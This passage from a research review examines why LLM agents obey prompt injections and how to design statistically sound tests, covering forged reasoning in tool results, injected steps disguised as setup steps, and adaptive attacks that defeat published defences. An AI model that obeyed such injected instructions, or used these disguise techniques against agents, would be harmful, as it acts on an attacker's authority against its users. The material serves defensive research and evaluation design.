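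Their experiments with imitated reasoning rule out the alternative explanation that the attack text works by being persuasive. They added forged reasoning in the target model's style to harmful requests, and the attacks succeeded 61% of the time. When a language model rewrote the same argument in ordinary prose, the rate fell to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the rewriting also lowered the probe's estimate of the probability that the forged text was the model's own reasoning, from 79% to 29%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%), so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. Replacing a single two-word phrase typical of the model's reasoning lowered the success rate from 61% to 42%.

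Most of those requests were in user messages, but the forged reasoning also worked in tool results. Plain injections on a web page succeeded in 26% of runs on gpt-oss-20b and in 0% to 2% on the other models tested. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rates to between 56% and 70%.

### Position and perceived role

Role confusion could also explain some effects of position. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly marked system prompt after 100 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave the unmarked text at the very start a nearly 100% probability of being a system message, and gave the real system prompt about 5%. Being early made text look like a system message, and the markers had almost no effect.

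This can't explain why the top of a README might work better than the bottom. By the time an agent opens the file, its input is usually far longer than 100 tokens, so both ends of the file come too late to look like a system message. But it may help explain why models sometimes ignore real system prompts. In 160 conflicts between system and user instructions from Geng and colleagues' prompts, the balance between the two perceived roles predicted which instruction would win with an AUROC of 0.74, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the number of tokens alone gave an AUROC of 0.59.

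### Comparing attention with perceived role

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested measures of attention and perceived role on the same attacks. The tests used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts on each of two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacks from harmless prompts, separately for attacks that succeeded and those that failed. PIShield is a detector trained to recognise the presence of an injection.

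| Measure | Qwen, succeeded | Qwen, failed | Gemma, succeeded | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of attention to the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Resemblance to a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The attention measure identified successful attacks better than the perceived-role measure did, but this doesn't show that attention is the better explanation. Attention was measured at the last token before the answer, when the model may already be computing a compliant answer. The role measure also fit the theory poorly, because it measured resemblance to system messages, while many injections imitate the user.

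The selection of attacks may also have raised some of the scores. To get more successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with versions that ended with an extra sentence telling the model to treat the injected text as authoritative. These versions made up 234 of Gemma's 569 successes, so the measures may partly have detected the added sentence. They made up only 53 of Qwen's 800 successes, too few to explain its high score for attention.

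A model can recognise an attack and obey anyway, which is a further difficulty for the role confusion explanation. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, which examined 634 turns that contained an injection and that an internal probe had flagged. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did not act to avoid it. A model that has identified a danger in a tool result has probably not mistaken the text for the user's, so role confusion can't account for every successful attack.

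### Evidence for learned deference

The evidence for learned deference is mainly behavioural. Jia and colleagues' disguised scripts and Yang and colleagues' "preflight" steps show that agents often carry out steps that look necessary. But neither study examined or changed what the models had learned in training.

*IterInject* gives another behavioural example, in which the researchers tried to make Claude Code running MiniMax-M2.1 print a harmless marker string. The first two versions of the attack ordered the agent to print the string, and it only partly complied. The third version presented the string as the required format of the answer, and it succeeded. Chen and colleagues say they saw this change from command to specification in several successful attacks. However, they don't report how often the change failed to work, and a third attempt might have succeeded without it.

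Their attack's average ASR also varied widely across AgentDojo's task sets, from 53.7% for banking and 36.4% for Slack to 17.3% for travel and 11.1% for office work. They suggest that the banking and Slack goals look more like ordinary user requests. That would fit learned deference and role confusion equally well, and the goals also differ in other ways.

Procedural disguise could also work because a setup step contains none of the familiar attack wording that models learn to refuse. The PIShield results are consistent with this, because failed attacks were easier to recognise as injections than successful ones. If this is the reason, the disguise only needs to avoid triggering a refusal and doesn't have to make the agent more willing to follow the step.

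A marker instruction, such as creating an empty file, could separate these possibilities because it is unlikely to trigger a refusal, whether or not the text presents it as a setup step. If the disguise still raised compliance, the apparent need for the step would be influencing the model. If the disguise made no difference for the empty file but a large difference for a harmful goal, the better explanation would be that it helps the instruction avoid recognition.

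Even a clear effect on the marker wouldn't show that training had made the model deferential. Most setup steps are necessary, so an agent that follows them may be making a reasonable judgement from what it has read. Qwen Code's refusals of irrelevant preflights are consistent with this explanation.

Researchers could directly test whether training makes agents follow injected steps by fine-tuning two copies of the same open-weight model on the same projects and documentation. For the first copy, the projects' tests would fail unless the agent carried out every documented step. For the second, the tests would pass without some of the steps, and the example solutions would skip those. They would then give both copies unfamiliar projects with injected steps. If the first copy followed more of them, and the two copies were equally good at ordinary programming, training would be at least part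 of the cause.

### Changing one internal quantity at a time

Rewording an instruction can simultaneously change how much attention it gets, who seems to be speaking, and how necessary the requested step looks. A more informative experiment would keep the text fixed and change the model's internal state.

For example, researchers could shift the internal state of an injected command's tokens in a tool result in the direction that the probe associates with the user. If the model then obeyed more often, perceived role would be a cause of obedience and not just a predictor. As controls, they should apply the same shift to harmless sentences, to check that it doesn't just disrupt the model, and random shifts of the same size to the command.

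The experiment could also show how role confusion and attention are related. If the shift increased both obedience and attention to the command, researchers could repeat the experiment while holding attention at its original level. If obedience stayed high, perceived role would affect it independently of attention. If obedience fell back, the effect would depend on attention, and the two explanations would describe different stages of one process.

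Researchers can test the effect of position in a similar way. In a model that uses RoPE, they can change tokens' position numbers without changing the text or its order. The injected line would then be encoded as further away, but the sentences around it would stay the same. Any change in how often the model obeys the line would have to come from the encoding, provided that the new numbering didn't damage the model's performance on harmless tasks.

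| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Findings | Experiment that would separate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position bias | The same place is best for every wording | The theory predicts biases towards both ends of the input, but the best place in a file varies with model and wording | Change the position numbers and keep the text and its order |
| Competition for attention | Less attention to the user's request means more obedience to the injection | In *IterInject*, blocking the middle layers stopped 9 of 28 attacks and raising attention made 15 of 32 failures succeed; both tests also changed the share left for the user's request, so they can't isolate competition | Move attention from the user's request to neutral text and keep the injected text's share the same |
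| Role confusion | Making the model represent the text as the user's raises obedience, even if the text is the same | Ye and colleagues found success rates from 2% to 70% as Userness rose, for one command on one model | Shift the internal state towards the user role, with attention free and then held constant |
| Learned deference | Training in which documented steps are necessary makes the model follow more injected steps | Disguised steps often succeed, but the evidence is mainly behavioural and avoiding recognition could also explain it | Fine-tune two copies on the same documentation, with its steps necessary for only one of them |

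## Building a test that does not depend on one attack

In all of these experiments, a small change to the injected text can alter the result. Replacing one two-word phrase in Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning lowered its success rate by 19 points. Many studies of position or claimed sender report differences no larger than that. If researchers use only one text per condition, they can't tell whether a difference comes from the condition or the text.

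### One wording is a sample of one

Clark (1973) named this problem in psychology in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, and Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell the thought experiment he used in *Can We Count on LLMs?*. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. An experimenter tests many participants on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. A colleague picks different words and finds that people spell the verbs significantly better. Both results are true of the chosen words, but neither supports a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. Some words are easier to spell than others, and testing more participants doesn't correct an unlucky choice of words.

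In injection tests, framings correspond to nouns and verbs, wordings to individual words, and runs to participants. A thousand runs each of one neutral request and one setup step can establish very precisely that agents follow one text more often than the other. They don't show whether agents generally follow setup steps more often than neutral requests.

Suppose, for illustration, that two framings work equally well on average, but the success rates of individual wordings vary around that average with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A study that picks one wording per framing at random will find a gap of more than 20 points about a third of the time, no matter how many runs it does. With ten wordings per framing, the averages would differ by that much about three times in a thousand.

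In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, standard tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should, so a test with a nominal error rate of 5% would be wrong at least half the time.

Language models can be very sensitive to wording, even on trivial tasks. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 how often a word appeared in a list of 15 items. It was right 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6% when the list came first. With 500 trials per version, the usual margin of error is about four points. Changing the listed words also affected accuracy. On lists of 20 items, replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it from 48.2% to 29.6%. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones count better, but there is no reason to assume that wording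 doesn't affect whether they follow injected instructions.

Sometimes the wording hardly matters. *GitInject* (2026) tested an agent that handles proposed code changes on GitHub, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. One attack tried to manipulate the agent's approval of a change, and another tried to steal an access token. Another model wrote ten paraphrases of each attack for each of two carriers. All 20 paraphrases in CLAUDE.md succeeded, and all 20 in the description of the proposed change failed. This is good evidence that the difference between these carriers doesn't depend on a single phrase. However, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 70% for new paraphrases of an attack. The paraphrases also all started from one original text, so they vary less than ten texts that people wrote independently.

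Nobody can draw a random sample from all possible setup steps. A set of wordings represents only the process that produced it, such as three people following a brief or one model answering one prompt. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, repeated its comparison in three families of prompts and averaged the results. It states that its error margins don't cover wordings outside those families. Having several people and several models write the wordings, and adding texts from real attacks, would broaden the sample. A study should also report where its wordings came from, since its conclusions extend only to texts of that kind.

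### Choosing goals and markers

The injected goals are also a sample, so a study needs several. A goal that the agent never carries out can completely hide a framing effect, much as the deletion goal would have hidden any effect of file type in Guo and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4. At least one goal should be a harmless marker instruction, because a resistant model may follow it under some framings and not others.

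It helps if the goals differ in harm but require similar actions. In the README example, the agent could write a file to a shared folder in every condition:

| Goal | Contents of the file | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | Nothing | Obedience with almost no reason to refuse |
| Mild disclosure | The names of the project's files | An action that some users would mind |
| Serious disclosure | Invented credentials placed in the test environment | An action that the agent should refuse |

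The last two goals also require the agent to read something, so the match is imperfect. It is still much closer than the match between an empty file and a bank transfer.

A good marker should require a tool call, because Ying and colleagues' string goals succeeded much more often. The file name should be one the user's task would never produce, and it should change with each run so that a leftover file can't count as a success. But a random string of characters would look odd in a list of setup steps, so the agent might reject it. An unusual combination of ordinary words avoids both problems.

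If the agent never creates the marker file, the experiment can't show much about how framing affects that agent, at least with the wordings tested. If it often creates the file but never copies the credentials, it is probably refusing because the second goal is harmful, and the marker task will show framing effects that those refusals hide. Those effects may not carry over to harmful goals, so researchers should report the results for each goal as well as the average.

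### Writing the wordings and checking them

The researchers then write many wordings for each framing. If a wording has a slot for the goal, the same sentence can be used with every goal, so comparisons between goals don't reflect how different writers phrased them.

The wordings in each framing should be similar in length and equally explicit about the requested action. TRAP's modular injections are reasonably well matched for length, averaging 787 characters with a standard deviation of 98. *The language of prompting* (2023) tested 550 prompts that varied in grammar but not in meaning and found no correlation between length and performance on ordinary tasks. Length may matter more for injections, though, since position affected the single sentence and the long paragraph differently in Wanjura and colleagues' grading experiment.

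Explicitness is easier to overlook. If the neutral wordings ask the agent to create a named file in a named folder while the setup wordings only say that the file "should exist", the comparison can't separate the effect of disguise from the effect of vagueness. Matching can also fail because presenting the action as a setup step adds a reason for it, which makes the wording longer than a bare request. The neutral version can include a remark of the same length that gives no reason, such as a sentence about the project's history.

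One comparison in *AfriSyCo* changed two things at once. One prompt presented a wrong answer as correct, while the other attributed the same answer to an earlier response and also asked the model to check it independently. The paper therefore treats the result as a difference between two kinds of prompt, not as the effect of assertiveness. It also reports a more tightly controlled experiment, which separately varied whether the wrong answer was presented as a possibility or a fact and whether the model was asked to verify it.

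To learn which of the four parts of a procedural disguise works, researchers can test all 16 combinations, with each part either present or absent. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) does this for four kinds of social pressure under two system objectives. Its analysis includes interactions between each kind of pressure and the objective, but not among the kinds of pressure. Leaving out interactions among the parts would be a serious omission in a study of procedural disguise, because a claim that a step is necessary may only work when the step looks relevant.

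Before researchers run any attacks, people or a separate model should read each wording without being told its framing, and judge whether it reads as a setup step and whether it also claims authority or urgency. The writers can then replace wordings that fail. Checking first prevents researchers from discarding a wording because its result was inconvenient. *Decision Hijacking* (2026), which studies injections against a system that assigns probabilities to decisions, similarly checked before use that its paraphrases kept the attacker's goal, names and amounts.

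A check like this also makes a null result easier to interpret. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one framing was supposed to centre on an individual. A named protagonist appeared in 79.9% of cases under that framing and 43.5% under the other, so the framings did differ, but the win rates were similar (13.5% and 14.9%, p = 0.60). Without the check, a reader might suspect that the first framing had failed to centre on an individual. However, 43.5% is high for the comparison condition, and the overlap could have diluted an effect.

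### Crossing the wordings with everything else

A crossed design combines every framing with every carrier, position, task and goal. The following example has two positions and two framings. Its success rates are invented, and each is an average over many wordings.

| Position | Neutral request | Setup step | Gain from the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| End | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
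| Gain from the front | −5 points | 10 points | |

The average effect of putting the instruction at the front is

½ × [(10 − 15) + (40 − 30)] = 2.5 points

and the average effect of the disguise is

½ × [(40 − 10) + (30 − 15)] = 22.5 points

A report that gave only the averages would say that position barely matters. In fact, the front is worse for a neutral request and better for a setup step, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The interaction measures how much the effect of position depends on the framing:

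(40 − 30) − (10 − 15) = 15 points

*SameFact* (2026), which studies how models respond to the same safety facts under different protocols, uses the same formulas for its averages and interaction.

If the researchers had tested only a setup step at the front and a neutral request at the end, they would have found a 25-point gap but could not have told how much of it came from position and how much from disguising the request as a setup step. Jia and colleagues' comparison of SkillJect with direct injection has the same problem, with more than two factors changing at once.

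Even a complete table of averages can hide how much results vary. A rate of 40% could mean that every wording works 40% of the time, or that four wordings in ten always work and the rest never do. A defender could filter out a few exceptional texts but would need a different approach to a framing that works in any words. Because averages can hide such differences, *Decision Hijacking* plots the change in the attacker's chances for every case. Adding emphatic markers or an order to ignore earlier instructions lowered those chances on average, but they hardly changed in most cases and fell a lot in a minority. Publishing the success rate of each wording would be just as useful.

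*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that, for Gemma 4, the framing of a source outweighed the order of presentation by roughly four to one. This ratio depends on how strongly the study varied each factor, so a weaker framing or a longer document might have produced a different one. It also depends on the other conditions, since framing's margin over position was 0.774 on the study's scale without extra cues in the prompt and 0.316 with them.

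Testing every combination of three goals, two framings, ten wordings per framing, four carriers, two positions and ten tasks would take 4,800 runs. Running each wording with only two randomly chosen tasks in every carrier and position would reduce the total to 960, and both framings would still cover all the carriers, positions and goals. Saving runs this way is usually better than cutting the number of wordings.

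Some repetition is still necessary. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that a study with one output per prompt can mistake random variation between outputs for an effect of the prompt. Running at least some of the wordings several times under identical conditions shows how much of the variation is random. A mixed-effects model can then estimate the variation between wordings separately from the random variation. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes this kind of model as the usual remedy for Clark's fallacy.

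### Controls and held-out material

Every combination of task and carrier also needs control runs without an injection. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* adds comparisons whose result should be zero, such as swapping the order of blocks where order should not matter. Its two checks gave 0.011 and 0.003, compared with 1.054 for framing. In an injection study, researchers could start or end the file with a harmless sentence that requests nothing. If this changed how often the agent finished the user's task, some of the apparent effect of an injection would come from the interruption.

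Legitimate steps should be tested in the same crossed design as the injected ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent carries out 60% of legitimate steps with neutral wording at the front of the file and 95% of those written as setup steps. The disguise would then raise obedience to legitimate steps by 35 percentage points and to injected steps by 30. The agent would be more dangerous with the disguise but no worse at telling the two kinds of step apart. *SameFact* calculates its effects this way, from the difference between how often a model takes an action when the action is safe and when it is unsafe.

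Finally, researchers need to set some material aside before the first run. With enough factors, some combination will look effective by chance, and the only reliable way to tell whether it works is to test it on material that wasn't used to find it. *The language of prompting* found that good prompts transferred poorly between datasets even on the same model, and worse between models, so it is worth holding out wordings, tasks and models separately.

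| Held-out material | Likely reading if the effect disappears |
|---|---|
| Wordings | The effect belonged to particular texts |
| Tasks | The instruction fitted the original tasks unusually well |
| Models | The effect is real but specific to some models |

Researchers should hold out all the texts by one writer, because a random split would put near-copies of the same sentence on both sides of the split. The held-out model should preferably come from a different provider than the other models, since Sakib and colleagues' predictions about carriers failed for a provider they had left out.

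### A separation score from harmless probes

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, built a large test entirely from harmless instructions. They put the same instruction, called a probe, either where the model should obey it or where it should treat it as data. A model that separates instructions from data well should behave very differently in the two cases.

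They describe a model as a function *g* with two inputs, an instruction and some data. For a task *s*, data *d* and probe *x*, the separation score is

sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

where D measures how much the two distributions of outputs differ and E is the average over tasks, data and probes. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would score zero.

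Nobody can calculate this exactly, because a model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore give each probe a "witness", a word that almost certainly appears if the model answers the probe and almost certainly doesn't otherwise. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The witness is "murder". The practical version of the score is

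separation = (probes answered as instructions but not as data) / (probes answered as instructions)

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 probes when they are placed with the instructions, and still answers 600 of those 800 when they are in the data. It doesn't answer the other 200 in the data, so it scores 200/800 = 25%. The denominator excludes probes that the model couldn't or wouldn't answer even as instructions, much as conditional ASR excludes undelivered instructions. The utility score is the share of all probes answered when placed with the instructions, which is 80% here.

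Their dataset, SEP, has 9,160 items. The researchers chose 30 kinds of task by hand, then used GPT-4 to expand these into 300 subtasks and write the task prompts and data. The probes are 50 simple questions, each in a plain and a more insistent version. For each item, the researchers randomly chose whether to put the probe at the start or end of the instruction, and did the same for the data. SEP varies the task, question, insistence and position together, but it doesn't include framings such as a setup step.

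These results cover five of the nine models. The prompted version used a template chosen using separate data. For GPT-4, the template marked the data in the prompt and told the model not to follow instructions in it.

| Model | Separation | Utility | Separation, prompted | Utility, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 83.3% | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 79.2% | 89.5% | 83.2% |
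| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 86.0% | 49.8% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 84.8% | 30.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 36.7% | 92.4% | 15.3% |

Gemma-2B has the best unprompted separation score, but it answered barely a third of the probes when it was supposed to. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models separate better because they struggle to do two things at once, in which case a high score would partly reflect limited ability. Fine-tuning raised the average separation of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5% but lowered their utility from 67.8% to 50.0%.

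The low unprompted scores are less alarming than they look. The models had no separate input for data, so the researchers put the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user message. Developers train models to do what users ask, so a model that finds a question about crows in a user message has some reason to answer it. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge this, and GPT-4's jump from 20.8% to 95.3% suggests that much of its problem was not knowing which text was data. GPT-4 also helped to write the dataset, which may have given it an advantage. An agent study would put the probe in a tool result rather than a user message.

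Witness words can also produce false matches. One item asks the model to review code that merges two lists, with a probe about the animal that says "meow". The witness is "cat", which also appears in "concatenate", a word likely to come up in such a review. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) found the matching unreliable when they reused SEP to test attacks. They used it only to find candidates, then asked two model judges three times each and required all six answers to be yes.

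Later work gives some evidence that separation on harmless probes is related to resistance to injections. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vector for every data token by a fixed angle before the first layer, so that the same word is represented differently as data and as an instruction. Compared with standard models trained on the same examples, this raised separation by 12.3 to 44.1 points. Average ASR on BIPIA fell from 14.7% to 4.9% for text and from 15.3% to 8.8% for code, without any training on attacks. Adding a learned offset to the data instead gave no consistent gain in separation and almost no reduction in ASR. Separation and resistance therefore rose together, but the evidence is limited to fairly small models answering single prompts and comes mostly from one comparison between methods.

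### What harmless probes miss

The separation score measures whether a model keeps data and instructions apart. Its probes are harmless, such as a question about crows, so the model has no reason to refuse them. An attack can also fail because the model recognises the requested action as harmful. A model with poor separation could answer every stray question in a document and still refuse to send anyone's credentials, so the probes alone would make it seem much easier to exploit than it is.

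Comparisons of framings can also err in the opposite direction. A claim of authority might have no effect on a marker test because the agent nearly always obeys the instruction anyway. The same claim might make a harmful request more acceptable to the agent, or help it recognise an attack, but the marker results would not reveal either effect.

Answering a question also does the user almost no harm. An extra sentence about crows slightly clutters the answer, whereas an agent that runs an unfamiliar script has acted on someone else's authority. Marker instructions that require tool calls are closer to the script case, but only tests with harmful goals in a sandbox can show whether refusal would have stopped the attack.

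### Average effects and the worst case

Even a large sample of wordings can't show that an agent is secure, because an adaptive attacker keeps rewriting the text until it works instead of choosing wordings at random.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get around a model's rules). In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. The researchers attacked each one with methods that revised the attack text in response to results, including automated search, a trained attacker model and a competition with more than 500 people. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

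Two of the defences, spotlighting and repeating the user's request after the outside text, were prompting methods. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The published example of a successful attack on the second defence presented the malicious action as a prerequisite for the user's task. Repeating the task wouldn't help against such a text, since the agent would already be treating the malicious action as part of the task. An automated search found this procedural disguise, but one example doesn't show that it is the best strategy.

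The adaptive results are only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because a more persistent or imaginative attacker may succeed where an adaptive attack fails. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

Peng and colleagues' results show that a ranking of defences can depend heavily on the attacker. They compared their own training method, SecOPD, with an earlier one, Meta-SecAlign, on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. With AgentDojo's fixed attack, the two had almost the same ASR, 4.7% and 5.5%. On SEP, they trained a separate attacker against each model, and the attacks succeeded on 9.0% of examples with SecOPD and 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign. The benchmarks also differ, but six fixed attacks on SEP gave Meta-SecAlign an ASR of only 28.9%, so most of the increase to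 94.0% probably comes from adapting the attacker to the model.

Some of it comes from the number of attempts. The trained attacker had ten tries at each example and needed only one success. If the tries were independent, an average success rate of about 25% per try could produce 94%. For a real attacker who can try ten times, 94% is the relevant figure, but it shouldn't be compared directly with the success rate of a single text.

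The average and the worst case can even rank framings in opposite orders. In this invented example, each framing has ten wordings:

| Framing | Success rates of its wordings | Average | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup step | All between 20% and 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Claimed administrator | Nine at 0%, one at 90% | 9% | 90% |

The average across wordings shows whether presenting an instruction as a setup step generally makes this agent more likely to follow it. This is useful for explaining the agent's behaviour or predicting how it will treat ordinary text that happens to look like an instruction. The result for the best wording comes closer to showing whether an attacker can get through, which matters when deciding whether to give the agent access to a bank account. A low average shouldn't reassure anyone making that decision. However, a successful adaptive attack doesn't show which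 of its features made it work.

Researchers who report a best wording need to retest it on new runs, because the highest of several measured rates is partly due to luck. They also need to try the same number of wordings for each framing, since the best of 50 will usually beat the best of five even if the framings are equally effective.

The two approaches can be combined to measure how much placement or framing helps an attacker who is free to rewrite the instruction. Researchers would give an adaptive attacker the same number of attempts in each cell of the crossed design, then run the resulting texts on new tasks. In one cell, for example, the attacker could place the instruction only at the front of a README and could not claim that the step is required. If the attacker did equally well at the front and the end, moving the instruction would add nothing that rewriting couldn't achieve,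 even if position had a large average effect across ordinary wordings.

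## Sample size, analysis and models that rarely comply

An attacker needs only one injected text that works, but a researcher comparing two placements or framings has to estimate both success rates precisely enough to tell them apart. The number of runs this takes depends mainly on the gap between the two rates.

### Runs needed for a given gap

Rashidi uses the standard normal approximation for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, with n runs in each condition:

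n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The square brackets hold the chance variation in the two rates. The denominator is the squared gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the runs. The z terms set the error rates. For a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power), they add up to 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. Rashidi's authority and neutral wordings succeeded 60% and 25% of the time, which gives

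n = 2.80² × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.35² ≈ 27.4

or 28 runs per condition.

| Rates compared | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 60% and 25% | 28 |
| 45% and 25% | 86 |
| 5.7% and 2.3% | 518 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |

In Guo and colleagues' workflow tests, agents followed injected instructions 5.7% of the time when the instructions were at the end of the carrier and 2.3% when they were at the start. With at most 200 runs at each position, the study had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

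The figure of 28 is optimistic. It assumes the true gap is the 35 points Rashidi observed, but an estimate from 20 runs per condition is very rough. If the true rates were 45% and 25%, he would need 86 runs per condition. He also used Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative than the approximation, so he would need about 35 runs per condition even if the true gap were 35 points.

### Repeated runs of one task or wording

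The formula assumes the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one task usually aren't. Rashidi set the model's temperature to zero, which makes its output nearly the same each time. When he reran the 20 tasks at depth 1 with a lower turn limit, 12 attacks succeeded, as before, and he traced the only change in the outcome counts to a single task. He would therefore need eight new tasks to get from 20 runs to 28, because repeating old ones would add almost no information.

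The design effect shows how much repetition costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs in each group, where a group might be all the runs that use one wording, and ρ is the intraclass correlation. ρ is 0 if runs in the same group are no more alike than runs in different groups, and 1 if runs in the same group always have the same outcome. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of independent runs.

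Suppose ρ is 0.1 for wordings, which roughly corresponds to a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between wordings at these success rates. Ten wordings with four runs each then have a design effect of 1.3, so the 40 runs count as about 31 independent runs, enough to detect a difference between success rates of 60% and 25%. With this ρ, a single wording can never count as more than 10 independent runs, however many times researchers run it.

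This penalty applies in full when each group appears in only one condition, as each wording appears in only one framing. The same task, however, can appear in every condition. An easy task then raises the rate in every condition, and the comparison loses precision only to the extent that the difference between conditions varies from task to task.

The penalty applies in full to Guo and colleagues' comparison of short and long coding tasks. They report a conditional ASR of 10.7% for long tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.3% to 12.1%. An interval that narrow implies about 1,900 runs, but these came from only ten tasks. If ρ were just 0.05, the design effect would be about 10 and the interval would be roughly 6% to 15%. The same correction would widen the interval for short tasks from 20.7–27.2% to about 18–30%. The two intervals still wouldn't overlap, so the finding that short tasks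 are easier to attack probably holds.

Ignoring the pairing of tasks can also distort a result. Rashidi ran the same 20 tasks under each framing, but Fisher's test treats them as different tasks. McNemar's test is designed for pairs and uses only the tasks whose outcome changed between framings. For authority against neutral wording, Rashidi reports a p-value of 0.054 from Fisher's test. His published counts are compatible with a McNemar p-value from 0.016 to 0.14, depending on how many tasks succeeded under both framings, so the paired test could find the difference either significant or not.

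### A model for the crossed design

A logistic mixed-effects model can analyse position, framing and their interaction together while allowing for repeated tasks, goals and wordings:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁·End + β₂·Setup + β₃·(End × Setup) + u_task + v_goal + w_wording

The left side is the log-odds of p, the probability that the agent carries out an instruction it has read. End is 1 if the instruction is at the end of the carrier and 0 if it is at the front. Setup is 1 for a setup step and 0 for a neutral request. The values below reproduce the invented rates from the earlier example of a crossed design. Those rates were 10% at the front and 15% at the end for a neutral request, and 40% at the front and 30% at the end for a setup step.

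| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Log-odds for a neutral request at the front | −2.20 |
| β₁ | Change from moving a neutral request to the end | +0.46 |
| β₂ | Change from turning a request at the front into a setup step | +1.79 |
| β₃ | Further change when a setup step is at the end | −0.90 |
| u_task | How much this task raises or lowers the log-odds | Differs by task |
| v_goal | The same for the injected goal | Differs by goal |
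| w_wording | The same for the wording | Differs by wording |

The β terms are fixed effects, which the researchers want to estimate for these particular positions and framings. The last three terms are random effects. The model treats the tasks, goals and wordings as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies, usually assuming that the effects are normally distributed around zero. This allows the results to extend to new wordings of the same kind. Three goals are too few to estimate a spread well, so a study with only three should include a fixed effect for each goal instead.

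In the model as written, moving the instruction changes the log-odds equally for every task and goal, which is often wrong. In Guo and colleagues' coding tests, for example, nearly all of the documentation files' advantage came from two of the seven goals. Adding random slopes lets the effect of position or framing vary between tasks or goals, which avoids overgeneralizing such a result.

Detecting an interaction takes many runs. Detecting the 15-point interaction in this example with 80% power would take about 233 independent runs in each of the four cells. The reduced design of 960 runs described earlier has 240 per cell, which is barely enough even before adjusting for repeated wordings and tasks.

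### From coefficients to percentage points

To convert a prediction into a probability, add up the terms on the right and call the sum η. Then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

For a setup step at the end, η = −2.20 + 0.46 + 1.79 − 0.90 = −0.85, and p is 30%.

The change in percentage points that a log-odds coefficient implies depends on the baseline rate. The coefficient of 1.79 for disguising an injection as a setup step multiplies the odds of success by six, which raises a rate of 10% to 40% but a rate of 1% only to 5.7%. The same disguise could therefore add 30 points on one model and fewer than five on a more resistant one, even if its effect in log-odds is the same on both. Studies should report percentage points for each model as well as the coefficients.

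These calculations describe a typical task, goal and wording, with all the random effects at zero. The average over many tasks can be quite different because the conversion from log-odds to probabilities is nonlinear. If the three random effects had a combined standard deviation of 1.5, the average rates at the front would be about 17% for neutral requests and 43% for setup steps, a gap of 26 points rather than 30.

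The safest method is to predict the probability of compliance for every combination of task, goal and wording, first with the instruction at the front and then at the end, and average the differences. Researchers can get a confidence interval by repeating the analysis on resampled tasks and wordings. Resampling individual runs would wrongly treat them as independent.

### Confidence intervals and multiple comparisons

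For single rates, Rashidi and Guo and colleagues both use Wilson intervals:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), has no width at all when nothing succeeds, as if 20 failures had proved that success was impossible. Wilson's interval for 0 of 20 runs from 0% to 16.1%.

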